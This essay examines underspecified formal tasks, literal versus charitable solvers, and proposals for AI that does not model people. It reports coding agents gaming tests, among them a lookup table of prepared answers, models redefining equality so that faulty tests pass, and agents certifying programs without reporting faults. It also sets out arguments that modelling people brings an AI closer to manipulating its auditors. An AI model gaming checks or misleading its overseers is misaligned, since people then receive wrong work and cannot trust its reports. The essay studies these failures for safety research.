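# Literal and charitable solving of underspecified formal tasks, and what the choice means for AI that does not model people

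## Formal tasks, their gaps, and AI that does not model people

A formal task is a problem whose statement defines exactly what counts as a solution. Examples include proving a theorem in a language that a computer can check, writing a program that satisfies a list of logical conditions, and designing a beam that must hold a stated load at less than a stated weight. Because the test for success is exact, a machine can apply it without anyone's judgement, which makes formal tasks attractive for training AI systems and for checking their work.

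The weak spot in a formal task is its statement, because the people who write it leave things out. A machine that treats the statement as the whole task may return something that passes the test but is useless to the person who set it. To fill in what is missing, the machine needs another source of information, and the obvious one is knowledge of what people want.

For most AI systems, this is an ordinary quality problem. It is more awkward for one family of proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. These proposals would build AI that is very capable in mathematics, science or engineering but is intentionally given little or no knowledge of human minds. If useful work on formal tasks needs that knowledge, the proposals lose much of their appeal.

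### Specifications and what they leave out

The *specification* is the exact statement of what counts as a solution. The *author* is the person or group who wrote it and wants something from it. If a language model drafts the text, the author is the person who asked for it and adopts it. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the specification from the intention behind it. For example, a customer's wish for a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres is an intention. A requirement to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days and check each incoming call against it is a specification. The app is wrong if it disagrees with the specification, but the specification is itself wrong if it disagrees with the intention, and people do revise specifications for that reason.

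The *satisfying set* contains every solution that meets the specification as written, and the *intended set* contains every solution the author would accept after understanding it. In many formal tasks a checker can test whether a solution is in the satisfying set, but only the author can settle whether it is in the intended set, and even the author may have to look at the solution first. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same two sets to study how language models turn plain requests into logical formulas. They call a formula *sound* if it admits nothing the user did not intend, and *complete* if it admits everything the user did intend. They note that no automatic procedure can check either property directly against the user's intention, because only the user knows it.

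The two sets can differ greatly even for a very small task, such as *return a list in non-decreasing order*. The solver receives a list of whole numbers and must return a list in which no item is smaller than the one before it. The author wanted the input's own numbers in order but forgot to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. For the input (3, 1, 2), the intended set contains only (1, 2, 3). The satisfying set is infinite. It includes (1, 2, 3), (5, 5, 5), (7), and the empty list, which has no pair of items that could be out of order.

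Teachers of programming know this omission well. *Week 9*, a chapter of course notes on specifications, splits correct sorting into two conditions, order and *permutation* (the output has the same items as the input, each the same number of times), and points out that returning the empty list satisfies the order condition alone. *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide from the University of Washington, shows the order condition by itself next to a short loop that satisfies it by overwriting the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Standard definitions include the permutation condition, among them Donald Knuth's and the one that *What is a sorting function* quotes from the algorithms textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. The meaning of sorting is therefore clear, and the author in the example wrote down only one of its two conditions.

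A *gap* is a condition that the author wanted and the specification does not state. Here the gap is the permutation condition. A *reading* is one complete version of the task, with every gap filled in a particular way. Even this gap has more than one possible filling, as the input (3, 1, 3) shows:

| Output | Meets the specification as written | Reading A: keep every item | Reading B: keep each distinct number once |
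|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | no |
| (1, 3) | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 3, 3) | yes | yes | no |
| (3, 1, 3) | no | no | no |

Reading A is much more likely than reading B. But an author listing the distinct prices in a shop may well want reading B, and one who needs arbitrary ordered lists as test data may accept any output in the first three rows. For that second author, the same specification has no gap.

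In general, an author wants some of the things left unstated and does not care about others. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on natural and formal languages, make this distinction precise by representing a task as a space of possible outputs with explicit and implicit constraints. An implicit constraint is one the user expects but has not written down, and an output that breaks it is a failure. If the user is indifferent, there is no constraint. In a standard example from sorting, two records have the same key (two customers called Jones, say). A stable sort leaves them in their original order, but other sorts may swap them. Some authors depend on the original order and many have never thought about it, but the specification looks the same in both cases.

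Wagner and colleagues' scheme also allows for task authors who find out what they want only when they see a result, and for those who leave a choice to the solver's judgement but still consider some options bad.

That is why the definition of the intended set has to include the words "after understanding it". An author who has never considered duplicates still holds reading A or reading B, in the sense that they would complain about one of the two outputs.

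Wagner and colleagues describe formal languages as working at "full specification", with every relevant detail explicit. That is true of the meaning of what the author wrote, but the author may still have left something out. Current attempts to have machines write specifications show how easily this happens. One task in the study by Dai and colleagues asks for the last position in a list at which an item is smaller than the item before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They had a language model, Qwen3.6-Flash, write the specification 30 times. The correct version appeared 5 times. A more common version, which appeared 8 times, accepted every right answer but also accepted −1 for any list. With this version, a faulty program that returned −1 for the list (6, 0, 1, 2, 3), where the right answer is 1 (counting positions from 0), would have passed. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of the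 same skill, reports a similar mistake by the model gpt5.3-codex. The task required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but the model's specification checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted the pair (3, 6).

### Saying too little and saying something wrong

A specification is *underspecified* when it allows everything its author wants and other things too. The list example is one case. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), which concerns the rules devices follow to exchange messages, gives another from engineering. The rules allow a device to send a certain message at a certain moment but don't specify what the receiver should do with it, even though each sentence of the document may be correct on its own.

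A specification is *misspecified* when it says something wrong and so excludes solutions the author wants. Suppose the list task included the permutation condition but said "strictly increasing" instead of "non-decreasing". For the input (3, 1, 3), no list would then qualify, because the two 3s cannot both appear in a strictly increasing list. Repairing a misspecified statement means correcting what it says, whereas an underspecified one needs an addition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction in its audit of mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It also stresses that Lean's core program certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and cannot check whether that statement matches the problem the author had in mind.

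Usage in the field is loose (the Washington slide lists the missing permutation condition under "mis-specification"), and one very common fault can fall on either side of the distinction. This fault is a missing hypothesis, a condition that a mathematical statement needs but lacks. Leaving out a condition on what the solver may choose makes the task easier, perhaps trivial, while leaving out a condition on the cases that a claim must cover makes the claim stronger, and perhaps false.

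*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean led by Google DeepMind, has an example of each. Problem 728 in the catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by more than a constant multiple of log n. (Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) The source left the problem underspecified by omitting, among other things, an upper limit on how much larger a + b may be. Without that limit, a solver can set a and b both equal to a large n, at least when the problem's other constant is below 1. The two products are then equal, so the first trivially divides the second.

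The other example comes from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Take two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Green asks whether some member of the first set plus some member of the second must be composite rather than prime. He implicitly means large N, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1 both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, a prime, so this trivial case made the formal claim false. *Formal Conjectures* classes the fault as underspecified, because Green's text left a convention unstated. It is also a misspecification if one looks only at the Lean statement that a solver receives, because that statement is false.

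### AI that does not model people

A *human-blind AI* is an AI system designed to be capable in a technical domain but to have at most a very limited model of human minds. Three texts develop the idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a version called a "behaviorist genie". In this literature, a genie is an AI that carries out orders of limited scope rather than pursuing long-term goals of its own. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an undated article on a website about AI alignment, defines the behaviorist kind as one whose designers have steered it away from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models. It would still understand material things extremely well; Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions the ability to invent and deploy nanotechnology. The restriction is meant, among other things, to keep the system from manipulating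 its programmers, make self-improvement harder for it, and avoid "mindcrime", the possibility that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be someone who can suffer.

The article sketches two routes. In one, the system detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and passes it to a restricted set of permitted models. In the other, engineers build a system that does not improve itself and whose known abilities never included much skill at modelling people. A possible exception for the programmers bears directly on gaps. The system might be allowed a somewhat better model of some of their intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them psychologically, so its blindness to minds would be a matter of degree.

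Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the fullest argument for the approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By "human models" they mean models that an AI system learns from what people say, do or approve of, and models that imitate other parts of human thinking. Much safety research relied on such models, and they wanted more practical work on systems that do without them. They list four problems with human models: audits that are less independent, greater risk from bugs, mindcrime, and a greater chance that the system produces unplanned agent-like parts. In their example about audits, an AI designs a transit system for a city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If it also knows what inspectors approve of, the design may look good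 because it was fitted to their preferences. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a higher score becomes weaker evidence of knowing the subject.

Human modelling raises the *mutual information* between a system's outputs and the judgement of the people who audit them, meaning that each carries more information about the other. Kumar and Garrabrant want that quantity low. They concede that a system that does not model people can still produce a design that fools them, if people repeatedly reject bad-looking designs and adjust the system until one looks good. They expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges.

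Kumar and Garrabrant discuss manipulation as one of the harms that a bug in building the system could cause. Hiding activity from people, finding the loopholes they overlook and talking them into things are all much easier with a good psychological model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in building a system that understands people could yield one that exploits them. A system without such a model is further from that ability, whatever else has gone wrong with it. The points about audits and manipulation are both arguments about how such systems would probably behave. Neither rests on an experiment, and Kumar and Garrabrant say that they do not intend these arguments to be decisive.

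Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from such fields and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not thinking about anything outside those problems. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefits and adds some drawbacks. A model confined to those problems could still create other models that are not. Confinement might also greatly limit the system's uses, although protein folding or nanotechnology could be very valuable by themselves. And a system that cannot think about people cannot help with research on aligning other AI systems with them. A broader version of the idea appears in *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic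 risks* (2025), which names specialising an AI's knowledge in one domain as a way to reduce its cognitive ability and therefore the risk.

### The dilemma

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves see the trouble with specifications. Under the heading "Usefulness" they write that it is not obvious how to use a system without human models well, because information about useful behaviour comes from human preferences. Either humans must do all the work of turning useful tasks into well-specified tasks that make no reference to people, or systems that do not model humans must do it. Under "Specification Competitiveness / Do What I Mean" they add that explicit specifications are fragile, since they usually leave out things people care about. This is one reason designers prefer to give high-level instructions and let the machine work out the details. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine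 could do that without modelling humans.

An idealised *literal solver* accepts any member of the satisfying set and uses no information about the author's intention. Given the list task, it may return the empty list every time. An idealised *charitable solver* aims at the intended set by inferring what the author meant. It returns (1, 2, 3) for (3, 1, 2) because it has some grounds for thinking that people who ask for an ordered list generally want their own items back. A solver's *author model* is whatever information it holds about what authors want, how they write and what mistakes they make.

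Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AI systems by how much they understand of their users. The lowest system, when told to cure a patient's cancer, might propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, so people must check every side effect. A system one step up has a general notion of what people consider important, such as health, and needs less correction. A system higher still has a psychological model that predicts its users' behavior. The article warns that accurate psychological models might bring the system closer to being able to deceive its programmers, which is one of the things a behaviorist genie is meant to prevent.

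Together, these points form an argument against human-blind AI with four premises, each open to dispute. For instance, fixed rules might fill some gaps in a specification as a charitable solver would, without an author model, and a small author model might be harmless. If all four premises hold, a human-blind AI must either give unreliable answers to useful tasks or stop being blind in the way that mattered.

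1. **Useful specifications have gaps.** When people write down a task whose solution they want to use, the satisfying set usually contains solutions they would reject.
2. **Literal solvers use the gaps.** A capable solver that treats every member of the satisfying set as equally good will often return one that the author would reject.
3. **Charitable solvers need an author model.** The specification does not contain the missing condition, so a solver that supplies it must draw on information about what authors want, how they write or how they err.
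4. **An author model gives up what blindness was for.** A system with that information is one whose outputs can fit its auditors' judgement instead of the facts, and it is closer to being able to manipulate them.

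## How a solver that meets only the letter comes to use the gaps

The second premise, that literal solvers use the gaps, does not require the solver to have a motive, though it can sound like a claim about malice. An early thought experiment about how this happens features a device without a mind.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who is in a wheelchair, wants to rescue their elderly mother from a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner picks out the mother with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner adds a condition against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The device also has a regret button,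 and it makes any future in which someone presses that button extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam kills the owner before they can press it, which also meets the condition that no one presses the button.

The essay is about how much information it takes to state what people value. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the example is not about an AI, and that the essay does not argue that a very capable AI would fail to understand human values. The literal solver fits this reading, because it is defined by the information it uses, whatever else it may know.

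### Search without a motive

A literal solver can be very simple:

1. Put the candidate solutions in order of cost, cheapest first. Cost might be length, computing time or improbability.
2. Test the next candidate against the specification.
3. If it passes, return it and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The Outcome Pump roughly fits this description if cost means improbability. It also has a search budget, since it breaks down when the requested outcome is too unlikely.

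Suppose every intended solution satisfies the specification. The solver returns the satisfying solution that scores best on its objective. Ties aside, its answer is unintended exactly when some unintended solution that satisfies the specification scores better than every intended one. No step refers to the specification's author, so the solver neither targets unintended solutions nor avoids them.

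Unintended solutions are likely to be easier than intended ones, because leaving out a condition can add solutions but cannot remove any. Suppose the author wanted conditions A and B but wrote down only A. Every solution that meets both is still allowed, so the easiest allowed solution cannot be harder than before. If it is easier, it must violate B, because every solution that meets both conditions was already available. A solver that picks the easiest solution then returns something the author did not want. Erdős problem 728, for example, is missing an upper limit, so two equal numbers satisfy it.

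The result is usually called *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated but misses the outcome its designer intended. In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The reward left out at least two conditions: the red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. Training found this behaviour by reinforcing whatever movements raised the reward.

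Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They come from research on programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions, a process with no foresight. Both lists show that the behaviour happens across many kinds of search, but they can't show how often it happens.

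### The list example, one condition at a time

Returning a list in non-decreasing order is a simple enough task that we can follow the whole search. The input is (3, 1, 1), and the intended answer is (1, 1, 3). The candidates are all lists made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The solver tries shorter lists first, and lists of equal length in dictionary order. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

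| Condition added | Lists that pass, in the order tried | Answer returned | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | empty, (1), (2), (3), (1, 1), ... | empty list | 1 |
| Every number in the output is in the input | empty, (1), (3), (1, 1), (1, 3), ... | empty list | 1 |
| Every number in the input is in the output | (1, 3), (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 3), ... | (1, 3) | 7 |
| The output is as long as the input | (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | 16 |
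| Each number appears as often as in the input | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | 16 |

With the first condition alone, (1, 3) and (1, 1, 3) would also pass, but the solver stops before it reaches them. So the second condition doesn't change the answer, even though it excludes infinitely many lists.

In the fourth row, two lists still pass, and the solver returns the right one only because it comes first in dictionary order. For the input (3, 3, 1), the same two lists pass and the solver again returns (1, 1, 3), which is now wrong. An author who tested only the first input would think the specification was finished.

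The last condition, the permutation condition, closes the gap and makes the three before it redundant. Yudkowsky's essay is much less hopeful, concluding that no wish is safe unless the device shares all the values behind it. A list of numbers can go wrong in only a few ways that matter to anyone, whereas a rescue can go wrong in a vast number of ways. Most useful engineering tasks probably lie between the two. A beam must be strong and light, but its buyer also expects to afford it, transport it and bolt it in place.

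If the solver has to write a program instead of a single list, the shortcut is just as easy, because one line that returns the empty list works for every input. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by making changes and keeping versions that pass more tests, took this shortcut. When it had to repair a sorting program and the tests checked only whether the output was in order, it made the program return an empty list.

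In a more recent case, an author did try to include the missing condition. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs that met them, with machine-checked proofs. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the output to be in order, and it required a number to be in the output exactly when it is in the input and appears once in the output. An empty output meets both requirements, even though the second seems to force every input number into the output. No number is in an empty list, so both halves of the "exactly when" are false for every number. The model returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof.

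That specification accepts any selection of distinct numbers from the input, as long as they are in order. The example input in the task file has six distinct numbers, so 64 outputs are acceptable, but only one is intended. The benchmark gave the model no plain-language description of the program's purpose, so the model worked under nearly the same conditions as a literal solver.

### Search power and search order

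A solver that stops at its first success returns the same answer however much computing power it has, as long as it has enough to find one. If an unintended solution takes less computation to find than any intended one, the solver will stop at the unintended one even with unlimited computing power.

Early program repair shows what happens when a solver has enough search budget to find a gap in the tests but not much more. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined repairs by GenProg and two similar systems. Of the 110 GenProg repairs that actually passed their tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single piece of functionality. Qi and colleagues then strengthened the tests to expose the faults in the incorrect repairs and ran GenProg again, but it found no repairs. They suggest that the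 correct repairs may have been outside the set of changes GenProg could make, or that its search may have been too inefficient to find them.

Many tasks also require the best solution, such as the lightest beam or the program that passes the most tests, so the solver keeps searching after its first success. With more power, it can replace an intended solution with an unintended one. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would have missed. A solver that examines every candidate will find every gap and use any that improves its score.

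In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written description of a large program and a set of visible tests, then scored the result on hidden tests that added no new requirements. In one run of a task to build a C compiler, the agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same run also produced a program that looked up the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table of prepared answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search that chose among the candidate programs ranked them by visible score, so it selected the lookup table over the real compiler.

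Search order can help the task's author. A solver whose habits come from human work will try human-looking solutions early, and may find an intended one before it finds one that uses the gap. Qi and colleagues describe such a system, Prophet, which learned features of successful human repairs and used them to rank its candidates. It correctly repaired 14 of the defects in GenProg's test collection, while GenProg correctly repaired 2. This protection is partly luck, because the habit isn't based on the particular author. Someone who asked for a sorted list, and forgot to say that each distinct number should appear only once, would probably get an ordinary sort. A habit learned from human repairs also already carries some information about what authors want.

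A small calculation shows how number and cost combine. Suppose a solver proposes candidates at random until one passes, and each extra unit of cost (one more line of code, say) halves the chance that it proposes a given candidate. Let *q* be the share of satisfying solutions that are unintended, and suppose each of these is *k* units cheaper than each intended solution. There are then *q* unintended solutions for every 1 − *q* intended ones, and each of them comes up 2^*k* times as often. The odds that the solver returns an unintended solution are therefore

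*q* / (1 − *q*) × 2^*k*.

| Share of satisfying solutions that are unintended | 5 units dearer | Same cost | 3 units cheaper | 10 units cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1% | 7% | 91% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 22% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

The halving is assumed for easy arithmetic, but the pattern holds for any steady penalty on effort. A rare exploit becomes the likely answer if it takes little enough effort, and even a very common one is unlikely if it takes too much. Human-looking habits can offset this effect. If they make each intended solution 1,000 times more likely to come up, they roughly cancel a saving of ten units of effort. The risk also grows with the number of gaps in a task. With ten independent gaps, each with a 7% chance of an unintended result, the chance of at least one is about 50%.

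### Omissions that do no harm

An omission is not necessarily a problem. Some omissions are deliberate, and programmers have built methods on the freedom they leave. In refinement-based programming, a developer starts with a loose specification and makes it more definite step by step. A step is correct if the new version does nothing that the old one ruled out. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) applies this standard to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. When a compiler rewrites a program, the new program may behave only in ways the old one permitted. Where the old program's behaviour was undefined, the compiler may produce any behaviour.

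*SpecGuardBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can write reliable checks from plain-language specifications, builds the same freedom into its tasks. Each of its 291 specifications comes with at least one valid alternative implementation, and a check that accepted only one implementation would be too strict. Proofs are freer still. As Bursuc and colleagues explain, later theorems in Lean can depend on what an earlier theorem states but not on how its proof went, so for that purpose any valid proof will do. (A mathematician who hopes to learn *why* the theorem is true may still be disappointed.)

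Freedom of this kind is not a gap at all, but a real gap can be harmless too, in either of two ways.

The stated conditions may already imply the missing one. Someone who asks for the shortest route between two towns does not need to add that it should not pass through any town twice, because a route that did would be longer. The omission is then harmless whether the solver is literal or charitable.

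The solver's answer may also happen to meet the missing condition. With the first three conditions in the list example and the input (3, 1, 2), the shortest list that passes is (1, 2, 3), which is correct even though the specification doesn't limit how often each number appears. The faulty specification in *Verus-SpecGym* that accepted the pair (3, 6) may be similar. The task was to split a run of consecutive whole numbers into pairs with no common factor above 1. The obvious method is to pair each number with its neighbour, and neighbours never share such a factor, so a solver that used this method would satisfy the author despite the weak condition. This second kind of harmlessness is fragile, because a different input or search order can lead to an answer that fails the missing condition.

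Software can detect that a specification leaves something open. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a check that takes two calls to the same function with the same input and tries to prove from the specification that their results are equal. A failed proof is evidence that the specification is weak. The order condition would fail this check, since the empty list and (1) both satisfy it for the same input. But a request for any shortest route would also fail whenever two routes tie, and the author may be happy with either, so failing the check doesn't show whether the author would object to the gap.

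At the extreme, *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a program verifier accepts a specification whose only condition is "true". Every program that finishes meets it, so a solver that tries shorter programs first would return the shortest one that finishes.

### What recent measurements add

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source in their benchmark and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak. They call these still valid tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended", and note that in one of their three languages the models were correct to give trivial solutions to weak specifications. That is fair from the solver's side, but whoever wrote the specification still has a program that does the wrong thing.

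*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, the benchmark that supplied the faulty sort-and-deduplicate task. It found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 problems, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Agents could report a fault instead of producing a program and a proof, but Claude Opus 4.6 still certified programs for 13 of the 17 problems whose fault had weakened the specification. It did so for 21 of the 64 problems with other faults, which more often stopped the proof. The 13 programs may still be what was intended, because a program that does everything the problem's author wanted also meets a weaker specification.

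Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests come closer to measuring what task authors get. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in almost every case, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. In the worst tenth of runs, the difference grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only a modest part of the variation.

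Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which overstates how much of it was trickery. Lookup tables and other deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features separately and the features failed when used together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share information about the tables. A search that tries the easiest solutions first would produce this result, since the visible tests did not require the shared structure. But some of the difference came from inability. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the database task's difference fell from 35 points to 9, while the compiler task's rose by 25 points. The added tests helped where the agent could do the extra work, and elsewhere they probably just made the task harder.

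Whether stronger models do this more or less seems to depend on the task. Zhao and colleagues found smaller differences for stronger models, though never zero. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that more capable models generally exploited tests more, with exceptions among the Claude models. They had altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. These tasks therefore involved conflicts rather than omissions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks and 2.9% of another.

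The two findings are compatible because extra ability helps in different ways on the two benchmarks. In *SpecBench*, an honest solution exists but takes a lot of work, and a stronger model is more likely to reach it. In *ImpossibleBench*, no honest solution passes, so extra ability can only help with the exploit. Some exploits took ingenuity, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds.

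Instructions also mattered a great deal. On one set of tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, the rate at which GPT-5 passed faulty tests fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report them instead of working around them. The model could evidently recognise that the tests were faulty in most of these cases, but passed them anyway without that instruction.

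## What machine solvers did with flawed statements of mathematical problems

Most benchmark tasks exist to test machines, whereas mathematicians pose open problems because they want the answers. Many wrote theirs for human colleagues, decades before a machine could attempt them. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand such problems in his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to collect them, and since 2025 several groups have used AI systems to try to solve the ones it lists as open. Their results are probably the best available evidence of what capable solvers do with flawed statements of problems that somebody cared about.

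### 700 open problems and 13 answers

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. In one week of December 2025, the team gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical English rather than Lean. According to a companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), Aletheia's generator writes a solution, its verifier looks for flaws, and its reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out.

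The verifier passed 212 responses as potentially correct, and a team of mathematicians then read them. Most of the team did not specialise in the relevant areas, and they quickly picked out 27 responses for a smaller group of specialists to examine closely. Those specialists sometimes consulted outside experts. The team could not clearly grade 12 of the 212, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

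| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 200 graded | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed no solution | 488 | – | 69.7% |
| Team could not give a clear grade | 12 | – | 1.7% |
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% | 19.6% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading | 50 | 25% | 7.1% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |

Of the 63 technically correct responses, 50 answered a question that, in the team's judgement, Erdős had not meant to ask. Many of those 50, but not all, were trivial. The other 13 answered the intended problem, but nine of those problems turned out to have solutions in the literature already.

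Since the first grading, the number of solutions that looked new has fallen from as high as nine to four, and the count of 13 was also once substantially higher. Feng and colleagues attribute these reductions to the difficulty of tracing earlier literature, and none to faulty proofs. The split into 137, 50 and 13 is the same in their February 2026 version and the companion paper's March version.

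Aletheia gave a correct answer to an unintended question on 50 of 700 problems, or 7%, so the results do not mean that it misreads four problems in five. The 50 look like a lot beside the 13 correct answers to the intended question only because the intended problems are so hard. When a solver can hardly ever solve the intended problem, most of the answers that pass a check of the proofs will be answers to something easier. *ImpossibleBench* created the same situation on purpose by making sure that no honest solution could pass. The 7% may underestimate how often Aletheia misreads problems, because some of the 137 wrong proofs may also have addressed the wrong question.

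Feng and colleagues report that the longest and most arduous step was the last, in which they checked whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. They add that formal verification can't help with either question.

### Where the unintended readings came from

In some cases, the website or one of Erdős's own papers had left something out or copied something wrongly, which made the problem too easy. More often, according to Feng and colleagues, a term had several valid meanings. Bloom's site lists the definitions it uses, but the team had not given these to Aletheia.

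One of the terms was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g by adding up products f(a)·g(b) over certain pairs of whole numbers. An additive convolution at n uses the pairs with a + b = n, and a Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs with a × b = n. For n = 4 and positive numbers, the additive convolution uses (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), while the Dirichlet convolution uses (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). A theorem about one may be hopeless or trivial to prove for the other.

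For most of the 50, then, the missing condition was available in writing, and adding a page of definitions to the prompt would have supplied it without anyone having to guess what Erdős wanted. (Aletheia could also search the web, so it may have been able to find the definitions itself.)

Feng and colleagues make a stronger claim in the companion paper. They write that whenever a question leaves room for ambiguity, the model tends to misinterpret it in the way that is "easiest to answer", even where a human expert would immediately see that this reading was not intended. They connect this tendency to specification gaming.

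The counts alone do not establish such a tendency. Suppose that 100 of the 700 statements had an easy unintended reading that Aletheia could always solve, and that it chose between readings by tossing a coin. It would produce the same 50 unintended answers without preferring easy readings, and few intended ones, because most of its attempts at the intended versions would fail and the verifier would reject them. Repeated attempts could add to the effect, since five attempts, each with a fresh coin toss, would include the easy reading 97% of the time. The remark about a tendency therefore depends on what the team saw when they read the outputs. The cause makes little difference to someone who receives an unintended answer.

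A later trial went better. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice, with two newer base models, on *First Proof*, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians took from their own unpublished work. Each run offered solutions to the same six problems. By majority opinion, experts judged nine of the 12 solutions correct and only one a misinterpretation, and the other run had read that problem correctly. The improvement could be due to the newer models, which were considerably stronger, or to the problems, since the mathematicians wrote them up for this test and could check their wording.

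### A wrong letter and a missing condition

Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, also found flawed statements. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a blog post of December 2025, Alexeev reports that when he used it on problems from Bloom's site, he met faulty statements more often than he had expected. He sorts them into low-level slips in the Lean text, missing hypotheses, and high-level errors in which a mathematician overlooked something.

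The Lean statement of Problem 480 mistakenly required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that used this mistake and a "junk value", an arbitrary output that Lean's mathematical library assigns where ordinary mathematics assigns none. For instance, the library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0. The problem itself was sound, and Fan Chung and Ron Graham had already solved it.

A fault like this is a mismatch between the Lean statement and the English one, so a careful comparison of the two would expose it without anyone needing to ask what Erdős meant. Translation errors are also the most common kind of fault in *Formal Conjectures*, making up 252 of the 291 that its contributors had fixed. Aletheia worked in English, so it had no Lean translation that could be wrong.

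Problem 56 had a missing hypothesis. Numbers are pairwise coprime if no two of them share a factor above 1. The problem is to find the most whole numbers you can choose from 1 to N without any k + 1 of them being pairwise coprime. One method is to take every multiple of any of the first k primes. Any k + 1 of these numbers must include two that are multiples of the same prime, so they can't be pairwise coprime. Erdős conjectured that no larger choice is possible. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian refuted this in 1994 with a counterexample for k = 212.

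When Alexeev tried to put their proof into Lean, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2. For example, if k and N are both 2, the set {1, 2} obeys the rule because it has fewer than three members. The only multiple of 2 or 3 up to 2 is 2 itself, so the conjectured best set has one member while {1, 2} has two, and the conjecture as written is false. Mathematicians who worked on the problem assumed that N would be at least as large as the k-th prime, which rules this case out.

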